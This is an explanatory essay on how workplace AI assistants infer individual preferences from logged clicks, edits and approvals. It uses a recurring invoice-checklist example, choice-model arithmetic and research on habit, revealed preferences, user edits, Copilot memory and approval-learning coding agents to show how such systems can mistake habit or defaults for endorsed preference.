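# Learning individual preferences from workflow behavior without entrenching bad habits

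## Preferences, habits and what people endorse on reflection

Workplace software increasingly adapts to its users. Some programs use records of what each person clicks, approves, edits and ignores to estimate how that person likes things done, then change what they show, suggest or do unprompted. But preference is only one cause of behavior. People also act out of habit, because they are in a hurry, or because the screen makes one option easier to choose. Software that copies their behavior can therefore entrench a practice they would reject if they thought about it.

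In a hypothetical case, an employee pays suppliers' invoices using software that displays a seven-item checklist before each payment. The list includes checks such as whether the bank account matches the one on file and whether a second person approved the amount. The employee skips it every time. After a few weeks, an AI assistant built into the software detects the pattern and starts hiding the checklist behind a small link, which saves a click on every payment.

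When a user repeatedly skips a seven-item invoice checklist, the log looks the same whatever her reason. She may run through the checks in her head and not need the list. She may have started skipping it on small repeat invoices, where it was pointless, and kept skipping it when large invoices from new suppliers began to arrive. She may think the checks are worthwhile but have forty invoices to clear by noon. Or Skip may be the highlighted button, so that pressing Enter skips the list. Hiding the list saves her a little effort if she does the checks in her head, but if she skips them out of haste or routine, it removes the last reminder that they exist.

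Four terms help distinguish these explanations. An *endorsed preference* is what a person would still want after informed, unhurried reflection. The employee has an endorsed preference for working without the checklist if she would still choose that after seeing how many bad payments it catches and having time to think. A *habit* is a response that a familiar situation triggers through repetition, with little thought about its results, as when the payment screen appears and she automatically clicks Skip. *Convenience* means choosing an option because it takes less effort now, whatever its other merits. If she would happily complete a list that took two seconds but not one that takes forty, convenience explains much of the skipping. A *default* is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, or that the software offers first. The highlighted Skip button is a default, and the hidden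 list is too once the assistant has made its change.

Her record of skips is *implicit feedback*, which is evidence about preferences that comes from what a person does rather than what she says she wants. A typed request to stop showing the checklist would be explicit feedback. The checklist is part of *institutional best practice*, the way of working that an organization prescribes, ideally based on evidence about results. Even if she fully endorsed her preference for skipping it, that might not be enough reason to stop showing it, since the company also has a stake in whether she uses it.

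### How habits work

Psychologists use the word "habit" more narrowly than most people do. In their review *Psychology of Habit*, Wood and Rünger (2016) define habits as activated by recurring cues in the surroundings and largely unaffected by short-term changes in a person's goals, including changes in how much the person values the result.

Habits usually start as actions that people repeat to reach a goal. Each repetition in the same setting slightly strengthens a link in memory between the setting and the action. Eventually the setting alone brings the action to mind, and the person does it without deciding to. The cue can be a place, another person or the preceding action in a sequence. Software provides many cues of the last kind, since the same screen follows the same click hundreds of times a month. In one field experiment that Wood and Rünger describe, simple health behaviors such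 as a walk after dinner took from 18 to 254 days of repetition to become automatic.

In their best illustration, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it at a local cinema than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. When people with the same strong habit watched music videos in a campus meeting room, they ate little of the stale popcorn. Their taste was the same in both places, but the meeting room lacked the cue that triggered the habit. A system that recorded only their behavior at the cinema would have inferred that they like stale popcorn. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for the doorway he has used for years, although he knows that renovations have closed it, and corrects himself when he reaches the barrier. In most software, the Skip button works every time, so no barrier prompts the user to correct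 the habit.

Habit also affects what people consider. Wood and Rünger report that, in a series of travel decisions, people with strong habits of cycling or driving looked up less information, weighed fewer alternatives and focused more on their usual option. Time pressure, distraction and stress, all common in offices, make people rely more on habit. A log from a busy week therefore probably reflects more habit and less deliberation than one from a quiet week, though the clicks may look identical.

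Wood and Rünger point out that habits are also useful, because they protect a way of working from passing whims and give people a ready response when they are too tired or rushed to think. An accountant who automatically checks the bank account number first would probably endorse that habit at once. For *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing. Habit had triggered 65% of the behaviors, and 76% of all the behaviors matched the person's intentions. According to Silicon Canals, a website that covered the study, 46% of behaviors were both habitual and in line with intention, while about 17% were habitual and out of line with it. On those figures, an assistant that supported every habit would act in line with people's intentions more often than against them.

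These figures are less reassuring than they seem, for two reasons. First, people can intend to do something without endorsing it on reflection; the employee may fully intend to skip the list. Second, the figures rest on self-report, and people are poor at judging their own habits. Wood and Rünger describe studies in which people with stronger habits were more certain of their intentions and felt more guided by their goals, although their goals and intentions were particularly poor predictors of what they did. People seem to notice that they do something often and infer that they must have meant to. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* found the same gap in an experiment on helping with 809 adults and in a study of coffee drinking among 112 US students. Habit strength predicted behavior at least as well as inner states such as mood did, yet participants' explanations emphasized the inner states.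 So the employee could easily make the same mistake as the assistant and infer that she wants to skip the list because she often does. If the assistant asks her "Do you prefer to skip this?", her answer may rest on that same inference.

### What choices reveal

Economists met this problem long before software designers did. Starting with Paul Samuelson in the late 1930s, they worked out how to construct a person's preferences from what the person chose and could afford. These *revealed preferences* appealed to economists because choosing means giving something up, while answering a survey usually doesn't. Many economists also distrusted officials who claimed to know what was good for other people, and taking choices at face value left those officials little role. Implicit feedback has much the same appeal, since it spares users questions and appears to defer to them.

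Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) argued in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that economists had conflated revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Sometimes the two coincide, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock may be confused about risk, since workers in surveys rate that stock, on average, as safer than a diversified fund.

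They list five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. All but marketing could apply in the accounts department. Skip is the default, the list is long, and the employee may never hear about the bad payment that a check would have stopped.

At four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans, 25% to 43% of employees had enrolled six months after hire when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. It seems unlikely that the default changed so many people's views on saving. Someone who saw only the enrollment records, without knowing the default, would have drawn opposite conclusions about what these workers wanted under the two defaults.

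Timing does its damage in a subtler way, and Beshears and colleagues show how with a small calculation. Suppose a person gives anything that happens later half the weight of the same thing happening now, and applies no other discount. Put the checklist into their example: completing it costs 4 units of effort, and it saves 6 units of trouble a little later. On Monday, when she thinks about Friday's invoices, both the effort and the saving lie in the future, so she halves both:

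−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

The list is worth doing, and she plans to do it. On Friday the effort is immediate and counts in full, while the saving is still to come:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

She skips it. She has two sets of preferences, even though nothing about her changed between the two days and she made no arithmetic mistake. The log records only Friday's preferences. Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't determine which set represents her interests in such a case, so someone has to add an assumption about which should count. They still treat behavior as one kind of evidence, to weigh alongside what people report, what they choose when there is no default, and what they do once they have experience.

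Software that learns from behavior has the same problem. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that infer a person's goals from their actions. These techniques commonly assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random noise. On that assumption, a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke. Random errors cancel out as records accumulate, but a habit or a default shifts behavior in the same direction every time, so a longer log makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

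In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the systems that select what people see on social media. They argue that clicks and pauses track revealed preferences rather than "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Considered preferences are similar to endorsed ones.

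### Wanting to want

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) is a well-known philosophical source for the idea that people can stand back from their own wants. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, or desires to do something, from second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have. He was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. The standard example compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to crave it, but acts on the craving anyway. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, also craves the drug but has no view about the craving. A wanton can still have conflicting desires, but doesn't mind which of them prevails (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the essay).

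Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts both take the drug, so their recorded actions would look the same. So would those of an employee who skips the checklist but wishes she were the sort of person who didn't, and a colleague who skips it without ever having thought about it. Frankfurt's account gives an answer for the employee, because she already has a view about her own conduct, but not for her colleague. The definition of an endorsed preference goes further than Frankfurt's account, since it includes what he *would* want if he did stop to think, which is harder to find out. Philosophers also dispute whether reflection leads to one stable answer. Even so, the test has entered the design of AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts reliance on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it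 on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

### From one action to the next

Whether an assistant strengthens a habit or serves a preference depends on a chain of steps, each of which can go wrong separately.

Systems that learn preferences from workflow behavior start with a person's actions, such as clicks, approvals, edits or the order in which they take up tasks. An action may also be a *dismissal*, closing an alert without acting on it, or an *override*, replacing a system's recommendation with one's own decision. (Medical studies often call dismissals overrides as well.) The systems then infer preferences from these actions. Many use a *choice model*, a formula that gives the probability of each action from the values and other influences assumed to lie behind it. If the formula leaves out habit and defaults, their effects end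 up in the estimate of what the person values.

The system then stores what it has inferred about the person in a *preference profile*, which may be a description or a set of numbers. By this stage, "skipped the list on 60 busy afternoons" may have become "prefers no checklist," which leaves out when she skipped it. Based on the profile, the software hides the list, so the employee pays invoices without seeing it and the log records more payments made without a checklist. If the assistant counts those as further evidence of her preference, the result is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's output changes the behavior from which the system then learns.

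## How recorded behavior becomes a learned preference

Suppose the invoice software has logged 100 payments. The employee clicked Skip on 90 of them and opened the checklist on the other 10. Whether the software hides the checklist depends largely on what it recorded and which choice model it uses.

Some information is lost as soon as the software records an action. Developers usually decide what to log before anyone knows which details will matter. If the log contains the option she chose but not that Skip was the highlighted button, no later step can recover the effect of the highlighting. The choice model matters even more, because it determines how the software can interpret the 90 skips.

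### The standard choice model

The standard model makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(V(a))

Here V(a) is the value that the person places on action a. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Under this model, people usually choose the option they value more, and they make fewer mistakes as the gap in value widens. If two options have equal value, the person picks each half the time. If option A's value is higher by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2.2, 90% of the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) also includes a noise setting that multiplies the values. At zero the person chooses at random, and as the setting grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. The examples below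 set it to 1.

To estimate values, the software runs the formula backward. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, known as the log-odds, equals the difference in value:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = V_A − V_B

The employee's odds of skipping the checklist rather than opening it are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the software estimates that she values skipping the checklist about 2.2 units more than opening it.

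Now add a habit term, H(a), for the pull that a familiar screen exerts toward an action whatever its results:

P(a) ∝ exp(V(a) + H(a))

The log-odds are then the difference in value plus the difference in habit. At least two quite different employees could have produced the same log:

| | Value advantage of skipping | Habit of skipping | Log-odds | Share of payments skipped | Share skipped without the habit |
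|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No habit | +2.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 90% |
| Strong habit | −0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 90% | 38% |

The employee in the second row would mildly prefer to use the checklist, yet both explanations fit the log equally well.

A longer log only makes the estimate of the total more precise. The standard error of the 2.2 estimate is about 0.33 after 100 payments and would be about 0.03 after 10,000 at the same rate, but the software still couldn't tell how much of the total is value and how much is habit. The highlighted button would add a third term that the log couldn't separate from the other two.

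A change that weakens the habit without affecting her values could separate the terms, and experiments that rearrange the screen are meant to create such a change. Without an experiment, the software has to make an assumption about how habits work, for example that they strengthen with repetition while values stay the same. Her first few choices would then reveal more about her values than her later ones. That assumption is plausible, but it would lead the software to the wrong conclusion about an employee who started skipping only after she had learned the checks by heart.

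### Why behavior alone isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a much more general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how those wants turn into actions. The planner includes every bias and habit. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same actions.

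Some of the combinations are absurd. Perhaps the employee is perfectly rational and wants everything she does, including her typos. She might instead be perfectly anti-rational, always doing the opposite of what she wants. Or she might want nothing and have a planner that produces her actions anyway. Watching her in more situations can't rule any of these out, because each is consistent with whatever she would do in any situation. Even experimenting with the screen layout helps only if the observer already assumes that moving a button doesn't change her values.

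Armstrong and Mindermann show that when several explanations fit the employee's behavior equally well, choosing the simplest, as scientists often do with theories, doesn't identify what she wants. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. A realistic account has to include both her wants and her biases, and since these together determine her behavior, the account can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behavior. The absurd accounts need only that description and a line or so more, such as "she wants whatever she does." They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and a realistic account is probably more complex. Simplicity also can't distinguish the employee from someone with the opposite wants and a reversed planner, since reversing both adds almost nothing to the program and leaves the behavior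 unchanged.

In the invoice case, "prefers to skip" is a simpler explanation than "prefers to check, but has a strong habit of skipping," so a system that favors simple explanations would lean toward the first even if the second is true. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

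A common reply is that fairly modest assumptions may be enough in practice. If a system assumes that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, and that their errors take a few familiar forms, it can rule out the possibility that an employee wants to fail at everything. People apparently rely on similar assumptions to work out what their colleagues want.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues simulated agents with various biases. Instead of specifying each bias in advance, they had a system learn the planner, which is how an agent turns its rewards into actions, from the agents' behavior. This sometimes gave better estimates of the agents' rewards than assuming the wrong bias did. But the method had to use an approximate planner instead of an exact one, and the approximation reduced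 accuracy more than learning the planner improved it. They recommended combining learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

The reply seems right about the absurd cases. It is weaker against the second employee in the table, because someone can easily have a mild preference for the checklist and a strong habit of skipping it. Both rows describe ordinary people, so a system can't choose between them by assuming that people are roughly sensible. It needs a fairly specific account of the habit, or evidence from outside the log.

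### Assuming a particular weakness

Evans and colleagues show how much difference a specific account can make. Their model allows for two departures from rationality, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They represent inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A larger k means a more impatient person. Like the employee who plans on Monday to use Friday's checklist, a person who discounts this way can make a plan and then abandon it when the time comes.

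In one fictional example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut store on the way. Another branch of the same store was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense if she had wanted a donut all along. From this one trip, the model infers that Alice either chooses very randomly or failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the cafe more than the donut store, because she set off toward the cafe, but not much more, because she didn't walk past the donuts.

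In another example, a character eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model that allows only for random error infers a preference for donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the character prefers the cafe, which is a weak conclusion but goes against most of the choices.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to judge explanations for trips like Alice's, after showing them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation, above wanting variety or preferring the donut store. People who saw the three-meal pattern also did not simply assume that the most frequent choice was the most valued one.

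These results support the model as a description of how people interpret each other. They don't show that the interpretations are correct, because Alice is fictional and has no preferences to check them against. The model also has no term for habit. If someone stops for donuts because she always turns left at that corner, and not because she is tempted, the model would have to classify her as impatient, misinformed or random.

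Most accounts of how people read each other's minds assume that observers treat every action as part of a rational plan. In a series of studies reported in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues found that observers also take habit into account. Their judgments about someone's action shifted with factors that affect whether people act from habit or from a plan.

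So human observers already informally make the same adjustment as the habit term in the formula. They can do this because they know about circumstances that a log may leave out. A coworker who knows that the employee has paid the same supplier every month for six years, and that she was on the phone at the time, can give the skip less weight as evidence of her preference. Software could do the same if it recorded such circumstances and its choice model accounted for them.

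### Learning from edits

Three recent approaches turn recorded behavior into preference profiles. The first learns from users' corrections. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called PRELUDE. A language model drafts a summary or an email, the user edits it, and the goal is for later drafts to need less editing.

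The CIPHER algorithm has a language model compare each draft with the user's edited version and describe what the user seems to prefer, such as short sentences or a question-and-answer format. It stores the description along with the document that prompted it. When a new task arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents, combines the preferences it inferred from them, and adds the result to the model's instructions. The preference profile is a set of short notes that the user can read.

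*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory for a related method, which uses edits to retrain the model itself. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence in a single edit. The edited text is an example of what the user wants, so a developer can train the model to imitate it. It also shows a preference, since the user presumably likes the edited version better than the draft. And the amount of editing indicates how much work the draft left for the user, which the model can learn to reduce. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. If a user fixes only the worst sentence in a poor draft, for instance, the result is better than the draft but a bad example to imitate.

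Because the best kind of evidence varies with the user and the task, Misra and colleagues train a separate version of the model for each method, plus one that combines the first two. Once the system is in use, an algorithm tries the versions and increasingly selects the one whose output people edit least. In two simulated writing tasks, this approach did better than the methods that used a single kind of evidence.

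The theory depends on an assumption about users that Misra and colleagues call the balance equation. If version 2 of an email is nine times as probable as version 1 under the ideal model, a user must be nine times as likely to change version 1 into version 2 as to make the reverse change. Under this assumption, all the user's edits lean toward one fixed ideal, with some randomness. The equation has no separate term for habit, so if a manager automatically adds "Just checking in" to every email, those words count as part of the ideal email.

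Misra and colleagues also define the ideal model as the one whose drafts users would edit least, apart from a penalty for differing too much from the original model. A draft left unedited gets the best possible score for editing, whether the user thought it was excellent or had no time to change it. They argue that edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. That argument is fair for the changes users make, which take some effort and probably reveal more than clicking a button, but it is much less convincing for the sentences they leave unchanged.

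### Written memory

Microsoft uses another approach in Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes Work IQ, the part of Copilot that keeps track of users and their work. It has two kinds of memory about a person. Explicit memory holds what the user asks Copilot to remember. If she asks it to remember that she doesn't like the passive voice, for example, it saves a note that she prefers the active voice. Copilot also infers things about her from past chats, and these make up its implicit memory.

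Over about 16 months the evidence has moved from what people say toward what they do. According to Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026), a post from November 18, Copilot gained custom instructions and saved memories in July 2025 and began learning from chat history in March 2026. Microsoft is now extending memory so that Copilot can learn how people like to work in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and other programs. The post's examples of preferences include executive summaries at the top, a favorite highlight color and dates in month-day format. (Work IQ also holds reusable instructions from the organization.)

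*Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reports that, for users with a premium license, a feature called Work Insights draws on material including Teams chats, Outlook emails, transcripts, usage data and the user's role. The feature is on by default, and administrators can't turn it off without turning off all of Copilot's personalization. Microsoft (2026) announced on November 30 that Copilot Workspaces, where teams and Copilot share ongoing projects, is also getting a memory for working preferences and recurring instructions.

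Written notes have a clear advantage over numerical weights because people can read and correct them. Users can ask Copilot what it knows about them and tell it to forget a particular detail. According to Microsoft, if they switch off the use of chat history, Copilot deletes the inferences it drew from past chats after 30 days. For work accounts, the same switch can cover memories based on work content.

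A user can correct only what she notices and recognizes as wrong. If the system notes that she puts executive summaries first, that habit may come from a considered view about busy readers or from a template someone gave her in 2019. She is likely to agree with the note either way, because it accurately describes what she does. Some of the adaptation is also meant to be inconspicuous. In an account of how its staff use Work IQ, Microsoft says that Outlook adapts to observed patterns without asking users to set anything up, so that the inbox "just gradually feels more relevant."

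*From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IBA-Agent, a research system that deliberately searches for a user's habits. It is designed to carry out tasks such as ordering food or writing a report the way a particular user would want. Before each task, it runs several searches through the user's past conversations, including one for writing style, one for complaints and corrections, and one for "Repeated choices, default behaviors, and recurring preferences." The system counts everything in that last group as evidence of what the user prefers, although habits and screen layouts also produce repeated choices and default behaviors.

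IBA-Agent has some protection against overreading. A language model scores each retrieved passage from 0 to 10 for how clearly it reveals a preference, giving more weight to explicit feedback than to patterns of behavior, and the system drops anything below 5. Another search looks for trade-offs, including those between convenience and preference. These measures should filter out weak evidence, but they are less likely to filter out a strong habit, because it leaves a long and consistent record.

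### Learning when to ask

The third approach learns how much supervision a person wants. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built an AI coding agent that adjusts how often it stops to ask for permission. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, whose most common worry about such agents was subtle bugs that get past review. But few wanted constant interruptions, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at major milestones.

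Hedwig records which actions the developer approves or denies, what she corrects, and how carefully she reviews changes. It saves her corrections and instructions as short notes, which it gives to the language model when they are relevant to a new task. It also applies a statistical formula to this record to score each action that the agent proposes. In the demonstration, Hedwig silently approved actions that scored above 0.90, went ahead with those between 0.20 and 0.90 but flagged them for later inspection, and stopped to ask about anything below 0.20.

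The formula is a logistic regression, which has the same form as the standard two-option choice model. The log-odds are a weighted sum of 13 features of the proposed action, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Hedwig adjusts the weights after each of the developer's decisions. In Shukla and colleagues' example, three denials on one file make the agent more cautious there, and five approvals on another make it less likely to ask for approval.

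Hedwig treats the count of earlier approvals as a sign of trust, but a modeler would use a similar count to represent habit, since habits grow with repetition. Hedwig also applies a rule on top of the formula. If a developer has approved at least 90% of the actions in her history, it infers that she prefers fewer check-ins and lets low-risk plans go ahead without a separate review. As with the skipped checklist, log-odds of 2.2 in favor of approval could come from a developer who trusts the agent or from one who has stopped reading its requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and advise against treating them as stable preferences.

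Shukla and colleagues limit the effect of a mistaken inference. Developers can set hard constraints, such as a ban on editing certain files, that approvals never loosen. Security-sensitive changes still require review of the plan, whatever the approval rate. Developers can also see what Hedwig has inferred and withdraw trust for one kind of change without erasing the rest. The record of how carefully someone reviews changes might help distinguish trust from inattention, although the 90% rule uses only the approval rate.

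Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with the histories of two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Across 11 changes to a small program, Hedwig stopped to ask six times for the cautious developer, including all four times that a language model judge rated as necessary. It asked four times for the permissive developer, although the judge rated no questions as necessary. They ran each condition only once, and no real developers took part. The test shows that different histories lead to different behavior, but it can't show whether a real developer would want the new behavior. The invented developers had no habits and never got tired, because they approved and denied changes according to written descriptions of their preferences.

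### Simulated users

Much of the research on learning from edits has the same gap. Gao and colleagues evaluated CIPHER with GPT-4 playing the user, and Misra and colleagues adapted both of their tasks from that work. In such tests, the researchers write down a preference, a language model edits drafts to match it, and the learning algorithm tries to recover it. The simulated user doesn't leave a clumsy paragraph alone because the workday is ending, or change "utilize" to "use" without reading the rest of the sentence, so H in the formula is zero. Recovering V under those conditions shows that an algorithm can infer a preference from edits, but not that it can separate preference from habit.

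Simulation is cheap and fast, and the researchers know the right answer, which they rarely do with real people. Song and colleagues built a test of 6,962 tasks by having GPT-5.1 generate long conversation histories for fictional users, at a cost of about $5,000. Adding IBA-Agent to one language model raised its average score on the tasks from 66.9 to 81.9. The fictional users have temporary states, such as stress, that can conflict with their lasting traits, so the test covers one way behavior can mislead. But when a fictional user keeps shortening long drafts, it's because the researchers gave that user a preference for concise writing.

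*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested how well simulated editors stand in for real ones. In the first of two experiments, GPT-4o played users who had to adapt summaries of Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as young children or chief executives. One learning method showed the system the user's last five edits as examples. Another kept a running list of inferred preferences, somewhat like CIPHER. After a single edit, both methods did better than a system with no personalization, but then they stopped improving.

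The results were different with real people. Gröner and Chiou analyzed 30 participants who each worked through 10 summaries, and found that the method based on examples produced no significant improvement. The running list did, but only eight people had used it, and Gröner and Chiou doubt that the list caused the improvement. All eight seemed to have cut sentences with little rewriting, and there were signs of fatigue. Tired editors change less, and the usual measure of success would count that as evidence that the system had learned their preferences.

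The amount of editing was also a poor guide to what people thought. Participants rated how well each summary suited the audience before editing it, but the correlation between this rating and the amount they changed was only −0.32, where −1 would mean that editing tracked their judgment perfectly. Gröner and Chiou describe other researchers' criticism that an existing draft anchors the person editing it. People may treat the system's draft as a default and stop once it is acceptable, even when they would have written something quite different from scratch.

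GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate human editors more closely. That wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because researchers would still have to decide which habits to give the simulated user and how strong to make them. Using real participants doesn't automatically solve it either. Gröner and Chiou told people which audience to write for, so the system was learning an assigned goal rather than the participants' own taste. They also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished the task, 18 for going too fast and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. These exclusions were sensible for an experiment, and a looser filter led to much the same conclusions. But workplace software can't exclude users who are in a hurry, so its logs include their behavior too.

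## Clicks: automatic and deliberate choices

Clicks are among the most common entries in a workplace log, partly because they take so little effort. A click shows that a person noticed an option and chose it at that moment. It doesn't show what they would have thought of options they never saw, or whether they thought about the choice at all. Time spent on a page is also ambiguous, since someone may stay for ten minutes because the page is useful, because it's confusing, or because they stepped away.

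### Position on the screen

People click what they see first, and they tend to trust it. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) describes an eye-tracking study of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. They often didn't look at lower results. When they clicked the top result, they had already looked at the fifth only 9% of the time.

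In a smaller second round, some students unknowingly saw Google's results in reverse order. They looked further down the page and clicked lower results, so they were using some judgment. But the average position of their clicks moved only from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had still chosen the results Google ranked highest, which were now at the bottom of a ten-item list, the average would have moved to about 8.3.

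Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are informative but biased, and work better as comparisons than as absolute ratings. Students who clicked the third result, for example, had first looked at the second 83% of the time. Such a click is therefore decent evidence that they found the third result more promising than the second, but little evidence about the seventh.

List order also affects what professionals click. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the order was effectively random, yet the paper at the top got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. Citing a paper usually takes more thought than clicking on it, but economists can only cite papers they have noticed. The effect seemed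 stronger in longer lists and weaker in summer, when subscribers may be less busy. Feenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that busy readers skim the first few titles.

A simple correction is to split the probability of a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(click if seen)

Suppose an office program suggests two report templates, one above the other. The upper one is noticed by 90% of employees, and 20% of those click it, so 18% of all employees do. Only 30% notice the lower one, but 40% of those click it, or 12% of all employees. A program that ranked the templates by clicks would keep the less appealing one on top. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) recounts that researchers developed click models to separate relevance from such effects. Shuffling the order also helps, because each option then spends time in each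 position. The NBER has randomized the order of items in each individual email since September 2015.

Correcting for visibility isn't always enough. The Cornell students saw the first two results about equally often and still favored the first. Click order has a similar problem. *IncVNM* (2026), a recommender system for online shopping, treats products a user clicks earlier as preferred to those clicked later. But people tend to read from the top, so the order of their clicks may partly reproduce the order of the list.

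### When more use means less benefit

Position affects what people choose, but time spent also depends on whether they can stop. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

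Their model divides a user into an impulsive system and a reflective one. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive system, and the user continues to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to continue, and the user leaves if they have had enough.

The first item is worth v on average to the reflective system. After each item that it values, there is a probability q that it will also gain from the next one. Once it stops gaining, the remaining items in that session are worth nothing to it. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have been doing instead.

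A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part always includes the first item and lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. The unwanted part may be empty, because the impulsive system may not be engaged when the reflective system is ready to leave. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives:

Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

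Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The wanted part lasts 5 items, each with a net gain of 1. If p is 0.5, one unwanted item follows on average, at a cost of 1. If a redesign raises p to 0.9, nine unwanted items follow. A different redesign might leave p alone but keep the content useful for longer, raising q to about 0.92:

| Design | p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
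|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |
| Useful for longer | 0.5 | 0.92 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 12 |

Both redesigns lengthen the average session from 6 items to 14, but one leaves users worse off than if they had stayed away and the other triples their benefit. A designer who measures only session length can't tell which has happened, even with a larger experiment comparing the old and new designs. This is true even if the platform's only aim is to benefit its users, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

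The value of −4 assumes that the user starts a session. In the full model, the reflective system also makes that decision, and it correctly anticipates the average result. With these numbers, the user stops visiting once p exceeds 5/6, where sessions average 10 items and net value is zero. As p rose, the designer would see sessions grow from 6 items to 10 and then stop altogether. Sessions of 14 items would happen only if users misjudged the result beforehand or had no chance to refuse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of videos that people come across on other sites. Software that an employer requires would be another example.

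Longer use can be a bad sign even when people aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold people's attention when one short video would have been enough. If p is zero and a redesign raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers v from 2 to 1.3, the average session doubles from 5 items to 10 while its net value falls from 5 to 3.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for evidence beyond session length. A platform could check whether people come back less often as their sessions get longer, or ask them how satisfied they are after short and long sessions. It could also suggest breaks. If many people leave at a break, they were probably continuing automatically. Each of these tests relies on an assumption, for example that a break interrupts the impulsive system without annoying the reflective one.

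Users can try to correct the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the two-system model and gives the example of someone who puts on calm music while working. They choose the first piece deliberately, but the service plays the rest automatically, and their impulsive system determines how long they let it run. If the service learns from listening time, they may have to skip music they would otherwise have let play, just to influence what it offers later.

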